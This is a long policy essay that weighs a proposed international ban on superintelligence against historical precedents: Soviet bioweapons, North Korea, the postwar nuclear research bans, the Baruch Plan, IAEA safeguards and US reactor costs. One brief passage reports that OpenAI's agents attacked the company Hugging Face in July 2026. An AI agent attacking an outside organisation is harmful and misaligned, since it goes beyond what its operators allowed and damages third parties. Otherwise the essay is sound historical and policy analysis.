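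In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it, and the convention did not provide for routine inspections. Better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Two years later a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on a single day.

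A large secret project may not leak quickly. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, yet outsiders needed about fifteen years to get solid proof. The MIRI draft has inspections, rewards for informants and a way to trace chips, all of which the convention lacked. But Soviet scientists continued partly because they assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had not believed that the United States had ended its programme in 1969, although it had. Verification therefore has to convince the other side's scientists and generals as well as its diplomats.

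North Korea's case was different because other states knew what was happening. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and they asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and new reactors. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

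A long breakout time helps only if other states are willing to act during it. Other countries had more than a decade of warning about North Korea's weapons program, and nearly four years passed between its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its first nuclear test. They could not agree on a response strong enough to stop the program without risking an artillery attack on Seoul. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea kept its weapons.

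Yudkowsky and Soares find some reassurance in North Korea, because its leaders have never used their nuclear weapons and evidently don't want to destroy themselves. That supports their view that leaders would avoid a technology they considered suicidal. North Korea also shows that a poor, isolated government will accept heavy sanctions for something it believes will protect it.

### What China would do if the United States slowed down

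American opponents of a ban usually argue that China would continue its research. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined that claim in December 2026. It considered two ways the United States might slow down. The government could limit what companies use to improve their models, such as computing power or AI that automates research. Or companies could keep building but test new models for longer before releasing them.

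The analysis puts Chinese models six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow so closely. These laboratories save effort through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. They also copy methods that others have already proven, and buy the same specialised training material months later at a lower price. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power. IFP, the Washington think tank, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and thinks that distillation cuts that lead in half.

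If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might barely change. Limits on computing power would shorten the American lead, but by less than one might expect. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down for a while without an agreement and stay ahead.

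The estimates are rough, and evidence on distillation is scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to hide their models' full reasoning and block attempts to extract it. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the safeguards hold, Chinese laboratories are already learning less from American models, so delaying releases would slow them less than the analysis assumes.

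None of this would sustain a ban for decades if only the United States observed it. Without a leader to follow, Chinese laboratories would take longer to make the last half-year of progress, but they would catch up and then move ahead. The analysis supports a temporary American slowdown while the two governments negotiate, but a long ban would still need China's agreement.

Beijing's first reaction to the idea was hostile. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development worldwide and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused him of fearmongering, and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium, argues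 in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. Unlike Amodei's proposal, the MIRI draft at least applies the same limits to both superpowers.

China has held its companies back before. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that in 2023 Chinese firms delayed new models by three to six months while officials wrote rules for generative AI. Those rules were mostly about political content, so the delay shows that Beijing can slow its industry, but not that it would do so out of fear of superintelligence. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change China's approach to open models, but she expects it to respond as it did to COVID-19, by closing up instead of sharing what happened. That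 would make it harder for Americans to tell whether China was complying.

### Elections, companies and memory

Thirty years would include seven or eight American presidential elections, and every new president could reconsider the ban. The Iran deal was especially easy to leave because Barack Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, and his successor abandoned it within three years of its signing. Ratification would offer only limited protection, since the first Trump administration also left the 1987 missile treaty, which the Senate had approved.

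The coalition that would first support a ban could break up quickly, since it formed within weeks of one incident and some of its members care mostly about electricity bills or jobs. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centres merged with fears about AI safety after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Bernie Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson ended up on the same side.

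Matthew Barnett expects some of these groups to have the opposite effect. He thinks that people who fear losing their jobs, or who prefer things as they are, could keep a ban going long after it was meant to end. His example of a temporary halt that became permanent is the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which states wrote into a treaty in 1963. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The moratorium is therefore better evidence that states can restore a broken agreement than that a temporary agreement will last.

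Industry would push hardest for repeal in the first years, when companies still had their research staff and investors still hoped to recover their money. That pressure might weaken later, because a company earning steady profits from its existing models could come to like a ban that kept new competitors from overtaking it.

Fear of China may last longer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions or resources, such as abundant electricity, for a lead in AI, and that this anxiety could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of development. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that "every month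 counts". Under a ban, the same anxiety could lead Americans to treat any surprising Chinese success as proof of cheating.

A ban that worked would prevent the disasters that might remind people why it existed. A 30-year-old voter in 2056 will know the Hugging Face attack only from history. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what atomic weapons do, but the case against superintelligence would still rest largely on argument. Someone with an incurable disease could reasonably ask whether the banned research might have found a treatment.

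China's leaders also change, even without competitive elections. Xi Jinping is 73, so his successors would have to keep the ban for most of its duration. They would also inherit any commitments he had not put in writing. For example, his November 2026 understanding with Trump on human control of military AI appeared in none of the written statements after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

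## How was nuclear power first forbidden and then permitted?

Governments have banned research across a whole field of science before. After the Second World War, the Allies forbade applied nuclear physics in occupied Germany and all atomic research in occupied Japan. The United States made most domestic nuclear work a government monopoly. Between 1953 and 1970, governments lifted many of these restrictions but kept control of the materials and processes most directly useful for making bombs.

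Reactors and bombs both need fissile material, mainly uranium-235 or plutonium, whose atoms can sustain a chain reaction by splitting. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while a weapon typically needs about 90 percent. A running reactor also turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the used fuel in a process called reprocessing. Enrichment and reprocessing are therefore the two main routes to a bomb, and most nuclear controls concentrate on them.

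### The ban in occupied Germany

On 29 April 1946, the four Allied powers governing Germany issued Control Council Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*. It banned applied research in nuclear physics, rockets, jet engines, aircraft design and other listed fields. For research in a second list of fields, a laboratory needed written permission from the Allied commander of its zone.

Fundamental research stayed legal unless it was mainly military or needed an installation so large or unusual that a weapons programme could use it. A German physicist could study the atomic nucleus with modest equipment but could not build a reactor. Limiting equipment meant that officials did not have to judge every theory, and the limits on chips in the MIRI draft are appealing for the same reason.

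Only authorised laboratories could do research, and Allied officers could inspect them. The Control Council required each laboratory to register its staff and to report every four months on its projects, money and results, in enough detail for an expert to check them. Before starting fundamental research in a field where applied research was forbidden, a laboratory had to describe the work and its possible uses to the zone commander. Violators faced prison or, in serious cases, death. Scientists who had developed weapons during the war could keep their jobs, though senior staff who had been active Nazis could not.

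German laboratories filed reports, and the CIA's *Research Establishments* describes a complete set from the American zone for 1946 to 1948. Laboratories could have left projects out of these reports, but hiding a reactor from an occupying army would have been difficult.

The ban ended in stages as the Western Allies came to want West Germany on their side against the Soviet Union. In 1949 they let a West German government take office but kept power over disarmament and "related fields of scientific research", as the Federal Register (1949) records. Their High Commission then forbade West Germany to produce uranium or thorium metal or to build reactors. In March 1954 a British minister confirmed to Parliament that the three Western occupying powers still controlled atomic energy in West Germany, according to Hansard (1954). He also said that Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had offered two years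 earlier to pass laws against atomic weapons and to limit nuclear fuel to very small quantities.

The final terms were looser on civilian work. In October 1954 West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and accepted international supervision of that promise. The *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), published by German History in Documents and Images, exempts equipment and materials for civilian purposes and for scientific, medical and industrial research, so the ban now covered weapons rather than a field of science. In return West Germany could rearm within NATO, and the occupation ended on 5 May 1955.

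According to *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation*, the old restrictions expressly ended only on 1 January 1960, when the federal Atomic Energy Act took effect. An earlier bill had failed in 1957 because it lacked the two-thirds majority needed for a constitutional amendment, so some federal states passed their own laws. Meanwhile, the UK Government (1956) agreed in July 1956 to supply West Germany with research reactors and fuel. An American-supplied reactor started up near Munich in October 1957, more than two years before the formal ban on building one ended.

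### The ban in occupied Japan

The first ban in Japan was narrow. General Douglas MacArthur governed the country as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP). On 22 September 1945, SCAP ordered the Japanese government to prohibit research aimed at separating uranium-235 on a large scale (SCAP 1945). Every laboratory had to report monthly and admit Allied inspectors at any time. American investigators had found little sign of a serious Japanese bomb project. One team, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended allowing fundamental nuclear physics under inspection.

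Using American archives, Tanaka (2013) shows in *Burgeoning of Special U.S.-Japan Relations with Nuclear Energy* that Washington soon widened the ban in secret. On 31 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the seizure of all atomic research equipment, the detention of the researchers and an end to work on atomic energy "and related matters". Two weeks earlier, MacArthur's headquarters had given the physicist Yoshio Nishina permission to use his cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. In November American troops destroyed the cyclotrons at Nishina's institute and at the universities of Osaka and Kyoto, and dumped them in the sea.

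American scientists protested at once. Those at Oak Ridge, where the United States had enriched uranium for its bombs, called the destruction a crime against mankind. MacArthur's headquarters replied that higher authority had specifically ordered it, according to Papers Past's *Ordered from Above*. On 15 December Secretary of War Robert Patterson apologised and blamed a mistaken order.

The same day, the Joint Chiefs released the detained researchers and let scientists back into their laboratories. They kept the ban on atomic research and ordered regular inspections, but told MacArthur's staff not to publish these instructions. Japanese scientists therefore knew only about the rule on uranium separation. Tanaka finds that the occupation authorities had to rely largely on scientists' self-restraint because they could not openly explain what else was illegal.

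Inspections also became less frequent. In May, SCAP (1946) replaced the monthly reports with half-yearly ones and expressly allowed research that did not serve warlike activities. Its staff had concluded that monthly reports were "of little value" and created unnecessary work. From then on, the staff section responsible for a laboratory could check it through reports, visits or both. SCAP (1949) made the reports annual.

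In August 1946 the United States proposed letting Japan resume fundamental research and teaching in nuclear physics. Law No. 25 already allowed such work in Germany, which had come much closer to a bomb than Japan had. MacArthur's staff also had too few people to enforce a ban on all of nuclear physics. Some officers argued that the ban gave Japanese physicists a challenge, and that legal research would stall anyway for lack of equipment.

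The Far Eastern Commission, in which eleven Allied countries set occupation policy, had to decide. The Australian and New Zealand delegates thought the proposal premature, and the French and Indian delegates took a similar view. The Americans tried again in December with the State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix “B” of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946), which would have allowed only tiny amounts of fissile material for research and teaching. The Soviet delegate opposed any atomic research in Japan. The Chinese delegate recalled that Japan had used Chinese people in medical experiments during the war.

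The American delegation gave up and accepted a draft stricter than its own, because Washington cared more about sharing responsibility for the policy than about its content. On 30 January 1947 the commission unanimously prohibited all atomic energy research, "of either a fundamental or applied nature". The text survives in a cable from the Australian Embassy in Washington (1947). New Zealand officials later judged that a complete ban on fundamental nuclear physics would be unrealistic for any length of time, but the commission did not loosen the ban.

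The commission's rules made the ban easier to keep than to relax. The United States could veto new policies, but it could not use its veto to end the existing ban. The consensus rule in the MIRI draft would have the same effect.

The Japanese ban formally ended after six and a half years, when the peace treaty took effect on 28 April 1952. The treaty put no special limits on nuclear research. *A Look Back at the History of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy* (2025), by Japan's science ministry, MEXT, describes a gradual revival, in which interest in nuclear energy grew after the United States offered peaceful nuclear technology in 1953. The Japanese parliament approved the first nuclear research budget in 1954 and in December 1955 passed the Atomic Energy Basic Act, which restricted nuclear work to peaceful purposes. Japan first generated nuclear electricity in 1963.

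Neither Germany nor Japan built a bomb during its ban, but both were defeated, occupied and had little money for a secret programme, so their compliance is weak evidence that a ban would work among sovereign states. The United States and the Soviet Union also continued the research they forbade others to do, and both recruited German scientists to help with weapons.

### The American monopoly

The United States restricted nuclear research at home by taking ownership of it. President Harry Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Congress acknowledged in the Act that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined". The Act gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), control of the programme that the army had run during the war.

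The AEC owned all fissile material in the country. It also owned every plant that could produce such material, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. This exemption was an early form of a breakout-time limit. It allowed a university to have a small reactor, but the university had to get the fuel from the government.

Companies had little reason to invest in nuclear power, because they could own neither the fuel nor most of the relevant inventions. In *Public Law No. 585* (1946), the U.S. Congress banned patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons, revoked existing patents of that kind, and promised compensation.

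The Act's "born secret" rule covered information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to generate power. This information, called Restricted Data, was secret unless the AEC released it. Much of what an engineer needed to know to design a power station was therefore secret. A person who disclosed Restricted Data in order to injure the United States could face life in prison or death. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* notes that the Act continued the rigid controls of the wartime bomb project.

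Congress wrote down conditions for relaxing the monopoly. The AEC had to report to the president when a civilian use of atomic energy became practical, and Congress would then have 90 days to consider the report before the AEC could license that use. Information on industrial uses could go to other countries only after Congress declared that there were effective, enforceable international safeguards against military use.

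Congress never made that declaration, but changed the law as American interests changed. In October 1951, an amendment (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 235*) let the government conditionally share certain restricted data with other nations, although the promised international safeguards still did not exist.

By then, secrecy had failed to preserve the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, helped by information from spies. Britain, which had worked on the wartime project and lost most of its access under the 1946 Act, tested its own in October 1952. Secrecy probably slowed both countries, but after Hiroshima everyone knew that a bomb could work, and a government with uranium, money and good physicists could repeat the research.

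### Why international ownership failed

The United States also considered handing the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body. In March 1946 a group led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, completed a plan for doing this and submitted it to a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson. The group included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs.

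The Acheson–Lilienthal report argued that inspections alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons. If countries ran their own enrichment plants for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to prove that none of the output was going to weapons, and each country would suspect the others. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and operate every dangerous plant. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as research with small reactors.

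This would have made verification much simpler. Any enrichment plant outside the authority would have been illegal, so nobody would have had to work out a secret plant's purpose. The authority would also have spread its plants among many countries. If one government had seized those on its territory, others would have had plants of their own and time to respond.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch added stronger penalties for violations and presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Under his version, permanent members of the UN Security Council could not use their vetoes to protect a country that broke the agreement. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

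Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would discuss controls afterwards. Only the United States had any bombs, so its leaders would have had to give up their advantage before anyone could check Soviet compliance. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet leaders would have had to admit inspectors and disclose their uranium deposits while the United States still held its bombs. They also objected to losing their veto in a United Nations where the United States could usually gather a majority.

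The UN commission approved the American approach at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the Security Council could not act without Soviet consent. The talks continued through 1947 and reached deadlock in 1948. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the AEC, covers this period.

The order of steps was one cause of the plan's failure, but a fairer order might not have saved it. Joseph Stalin had made the Soviet bomb an urgent project in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor began operating on 25 December 1946, days before the vote. Stalin had little reason to stop while the Soviet Union was behind. The Baruch Plan is a clearer warning for an AI ban than the occupation bans are, because a leading state was asking an equal to accept controls.

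### Opening nuclear power to companies and other countries

Once the monopoly had failed, the United States changed course. It offered civilian technology in exchange for promises and inspections.

| Step | What became available | What stayed under control | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace, 1953 | An offer of nuclear materials and knowledge for peaceful use abroad | Weapons and the information needed to make them | Rivalry with the Soviet Union |
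| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | Privately owned reactors; civilian cooperation with other countries | Government ownership of fissile material | Rivalry and commerce |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | International help with reactors, fuel and training | Safeguards on what the agency supplied | Diplomacy and rivalry |
| Private ownership act, 1964 | Private ownership of fissile material in the United States | Licences; government enrichment plants | Commerce |
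| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Wider exchange of peaceful technology | Weapons; safeguards on civilian material in states without them | Fear of more nuclear-armed states |

President Dwight Eisenhower began the change in a speech to the UN on 8 December 1953. He proposed that governments give uranium and fissile material from their stocks to an international agency, which would use them for electricity, medicine and agriculture. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device four months earlier, and Eisenhower wanted to show that the United States had more to offer than bombs. If the United States kept refusing to share civilian technology, other countries could turn to the Soviet Union or Britain. The Soviet Union started the world's first nuclear power plant in 1954, and Britain's Calder Hall station began commercial operation in 1956.

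The Atomic Energy Act of 30 August 1954 (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 703*, 1954) replaced government ownership of reactors with licensing, which let private companies build and own them. A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and a second approval to run it. The Act provided for public hearings and court review, allowed licences to be revoked or modified, and kept penalties for disclosing Restricted Data. The AEC still owned the fuel and leased it to operators.

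This step was not based on safety evidence, since no country had a commercial reactor in 1954. The Act required the AEC both to protect public health and safety and to encourage the industry. The AEC still had to make a formal finding of practical value before it could grant ordinary commercial licences, a condition meant to delay commercial use until the technology had proved itself. The condition had little effect because the AEC avoided making the finding and licensed the early power plants as research and development, even when utilities sold the electricity.

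Companies were also wary of the risk. In 1957 an AEC study estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people and cause as much as $7 billion in property damage. Legislators didn't yet know how likely such an accident was, but they wanted a nuclear industry, and Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act that year. The act capped liability for an accident at $560 million, including up to $500 million from the government.

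The government next relaxed its rules after companies began to think nuclear power would be profitable. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a reactor at Oyster Creek, saying it expected the plant to compete with coal. On 26 August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson signed an act that let companies own fissile material under licence, ending the exclusive government ownership that had been one of the central rules of 1946. That ownership served less purpose by then because the government already had more fissile material than its weapons programme needed. From 1969 companies could also bring their own uranium to government plants and pay to have it enriched.

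### How safeguards and the treaty bargain work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Eisenhower had proposed, came into being on 29 July 1957. Governments never gave it the large bank of fissile material he had described, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Its lasting contribution has been safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Japan, which had been under a total ban on nuclear research seven years earlier, accepted the first safeguards in 1959 when it bought uranium through the agency for a research reactor.

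Safeguards resemble a financial audit. The operator measures its nuclear material and reports every receipt and shipment. Inspectors then calculate the amount missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits. The figures rarely match exactly, because measurements have errors. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. If a large reprocessing plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and could measure it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Accounting works well for a reactor, where fuel rods can be counted, but at a large reprocessing plant it needs much more support from cameras and inspectors.

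Early safeguards covered only particular reactors and materials, usually because a supplier had insisted on them. A country could accept inspections at an imported reactor and build another without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970, closed much of this gap for its members.

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and agree to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The nuclear-weapon states also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

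French and Chinese tests in the 1960s had convinced the United States and the Soviet Union that many more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep them from West Germany. The two rivals could therefore agree on a treaty that mostly restrained other countries. Agreeing to Baruch's proposal had been much harder because it would have restrained them too.

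West Germany and Japan feared that inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would expose industrial secrets or hold back their reactor exports, while companies in the nuclear-weapon states escaped the same burden. The model safeguards agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1971 therefore limited routine inspections to agreed points in each plant. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, committing themselves not to build nuclear weapons. The Allies had once barred both countries from building reactors, but by then both had large nuclear industries.

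### India's test and the return of export controls

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada agreed to supply in 1956 and that started up in 1960. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. India had promised both suppliers to use their help only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not yet exist when India made the deals, and the reactor had no international safeguards.

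India then built its own plant to reprocess the reactor's fuel. Its engineers had learned from technical literature and training that became available under Atoms for Peace. The government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and the United States and the Soviet Union had both studied such explosives for digging canals and extracting gas. India had not broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had not signed it. Its supply agreements used the word "peaceful", whose meaning was open to dispute, and inspectors could not have settled that dispute.

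India's test is hard to reconcile with one common description of nuclear controls. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) see hard lines between peaceful and military nuclear work, because a country can run a power reactor without reprocessing its fuel or enriching uranium to bomb grade. They note that the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries to supply fuel on the condition that the partner does not enrich uranium. Their description fits countries that accept such conditions. But reprocessing also has a civilian use, since France and others recycle plutonium as reactor fuel. India had a reprocessing plant because nobody had classed reprocessing as military work when the suppliers wrote their contracts.

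Supplier countries began to tighten controls on nuclear exports after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days. In September, a group of exporters that had been meeting since 1971 published a list of equipment and materials that members should export only under IAEA safeguards. The main exporters, including France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, called for particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology.

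The United States went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which required countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities in order to receive major American nuclear exports. The act also applied to existing customers after a transition period, and it led to a long dispute with India over fuel for the American-built power station at Tarapur. Canada and the United States could withhold new supplies, but India's CIRUS reactor kept running until 2010, and India kept the plutonium it had made there.

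## Why did nuclear power rules tighten later, and when were bans lifted?

Governments also tightened their rules on nuclear power stations in the 1970s, because of concerns about safety and the environment rather than weapons. Some writers blame the growth of these rules in the United States for ending construction there. Several European countries and some American states banned new plants. Many of those bans have since weakened or ended, mostly because governments wanted more electricity, and seldom because anyone had solved the problem that prompted the ban.

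### How the American rules tightened

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began to lose public trust in the late 1960s. One dispute concerned the small amounts of radiation that plants release in normal operation. AEC rules allowed a person at the plant boundary to receive 0.5 rem a year. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of an AEC-funded laboratory, claimed that 17,000 more people would get cancer each year if every American received the permitted dose. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation specialists thought the real risk was far smaller. The AEC nevertheless proposed cutting permitted releases about a hundredfold in June 1971, according to the official history by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

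Many plants already met the lower standard or came close, because in 1968 most had released less than 3 percent of the old limit for liquids and less than 1 percent of the old limit for gases.

A court decision the following month was probably more disruptive. Environmentalists had sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was not taking the new National Environmental Policy Act seriously. The AEC had planned to rely on other agencies' environmental assessments but now had to do its own. Utilities with nearly finished plants feared long delays.

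Critics also argued that one agency should not both promote an industry and regulate it. Congress split the AEC in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, responsible for safety but not promotion. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds some evidence that the separation made American plants safer.

In its first year, the NRC adopted the principle that radiation should be "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A plant that meets the legal limit must still reduce doses further if the cost is reasonable. Critics say this requirement can only tighten, because whenever protection gets cheaper, more of it becomes "reasonable", and the rule sets no dose below which a plant can stop making reductions.

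For releases from reactors, though, the NRC required operators to add equipment if it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem (one rem received by one person) of exposure it prevented in the surrounding population. A filter that prevented 100 person-rem a year was worth installing at $80,000 a year but not at $300,000. In 1995 the NRC raised the figure it used to judge new rules to $2,000, but prices had nearly tripled since 1975, so the value had fallen in real terms. ALARA can keep tightening requirements where nobody sets such a price, but it did not do so everywhere.

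Changes ordered during construction did more damage. Builders often started with as little as 10 percent of the design complete, and a finished plant still needed a separate approval to operate. If the NRC issued a new standard two years into construction, engineers might have to redraw the plans, and workers might have to tear out installed pipes or cables.

The fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows why the NRC kept adding requirements. In March 1975 a technician using a lighted candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, because cables for separate backup systems ran close together. The NRC later required plants to separate or shield such cables, which was sensible but expensive for plants whose cables were already in place.

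### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then ordered changes to control rooms, instruments, operator training and emergency plans, both at running plants and at those under construction. In its timeline, the NRC describes the result as stricter safety measures and more stringent oversight.

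A regulator has reasons to tighten rules more often than it loosens them. People will blame it for approving a reactor that later melts down. They are less likely to blame it for rules that make a safe reactor too expensive to build, because the losses are spread among millions of electricity customers who never hear of the reactor.

The NRC did try to limit this tightening. From 1985, it could generally order changes to an approved plant only if they would substantially improve safety and justify their cost, although it did not have to weigh cost when a change was needed for adequate protection. In 1989, after utilities had stopped ordering reactors, it introduced a combined licence that let a utility settle most design questions before it started building.

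### What the cost studies found

Researchers usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if its owner could build it overnight and pay no interest. They express it per kilowatt of generating capacity.

The cost of building American nuclear plants was rising quickly before the Three Mile Island accident. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that plants with construction permits from around 1967 cost $400 to $500 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars. Plants with permits from 1970 and 1971 cost $900 to $1,300, and most were complete before the accident. Costs then rose further and varied far more, with estimates of $840 to $3,540 for plants due to open between 1983 and 1987.

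In the widest international comparison, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much less in most of these countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. In their data, American costs rose most steeply for plants that were under construction in 1979. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, which plots the same data, puts the peak at nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, with construction taking 13 to 17 years.

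The paper drew a fierce reply. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of what a slow project costs. If a utility borrows equal amounts at the end of each year for n years and pays interest at rate i, a plant with an overnight cost of C will have cost

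C × [(1 + i)ⁿ − 1] / (n × i)

by the time it opens. For a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion, that comes to:

| Construction time | 5% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.13 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 12 years | $1.33 billion | $2.01 billion |

A twelve-year project at high interest rates costs nearly twice as much as a six-year project at low ones, even with the same concrete, steel and labour. Overnight cost is the better measure of how hard a reactor is to build, but a utility deciding whether to order one has to consider the full cost.

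Koomey and colleagues also questioned the data. The South Korean figures came from the national utility, and nobody had audited them independently. Koomey and colleagues argued that the French audit, the source for the other main success story, had left out €33 billion of a true total of €106 billion. In their reading, costs rose from the 1970s onward in every country except South Korea. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused different things, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimates and final bills. Lovering's institute also offers the data for download, which answers the complaint that nobody could check it.

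The critics are right that the South Korean decline needs an independent check, but their reading doesn't explain why the American increase was so much steeper than the others. The comparison is good evidence that something particular to the United States went wrong, though it doesn't show what.

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined whether American builders had improved with practice. Across 107 American plants, costs rose by about 115 percent with each doubling of total nuclear capacity. Costs also rose within single designs. In three of the four standard designs studied, all of which American utilities had built in large numbers, the first plant was the cheapest.

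They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 accounts and followed each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the cost increase. Regulation probably caused much of this, since supervisors had to document more work and engineers had to redo designs. But poor planning also increases indirect costs, and the accounts do not separate the two causes.

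Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, and another 30 percent to research and design changes. The remaining 40 percent or so came mainly from construction work becoming less efficient for other reasons. In one survey of six plants, craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or another crew was in the way.

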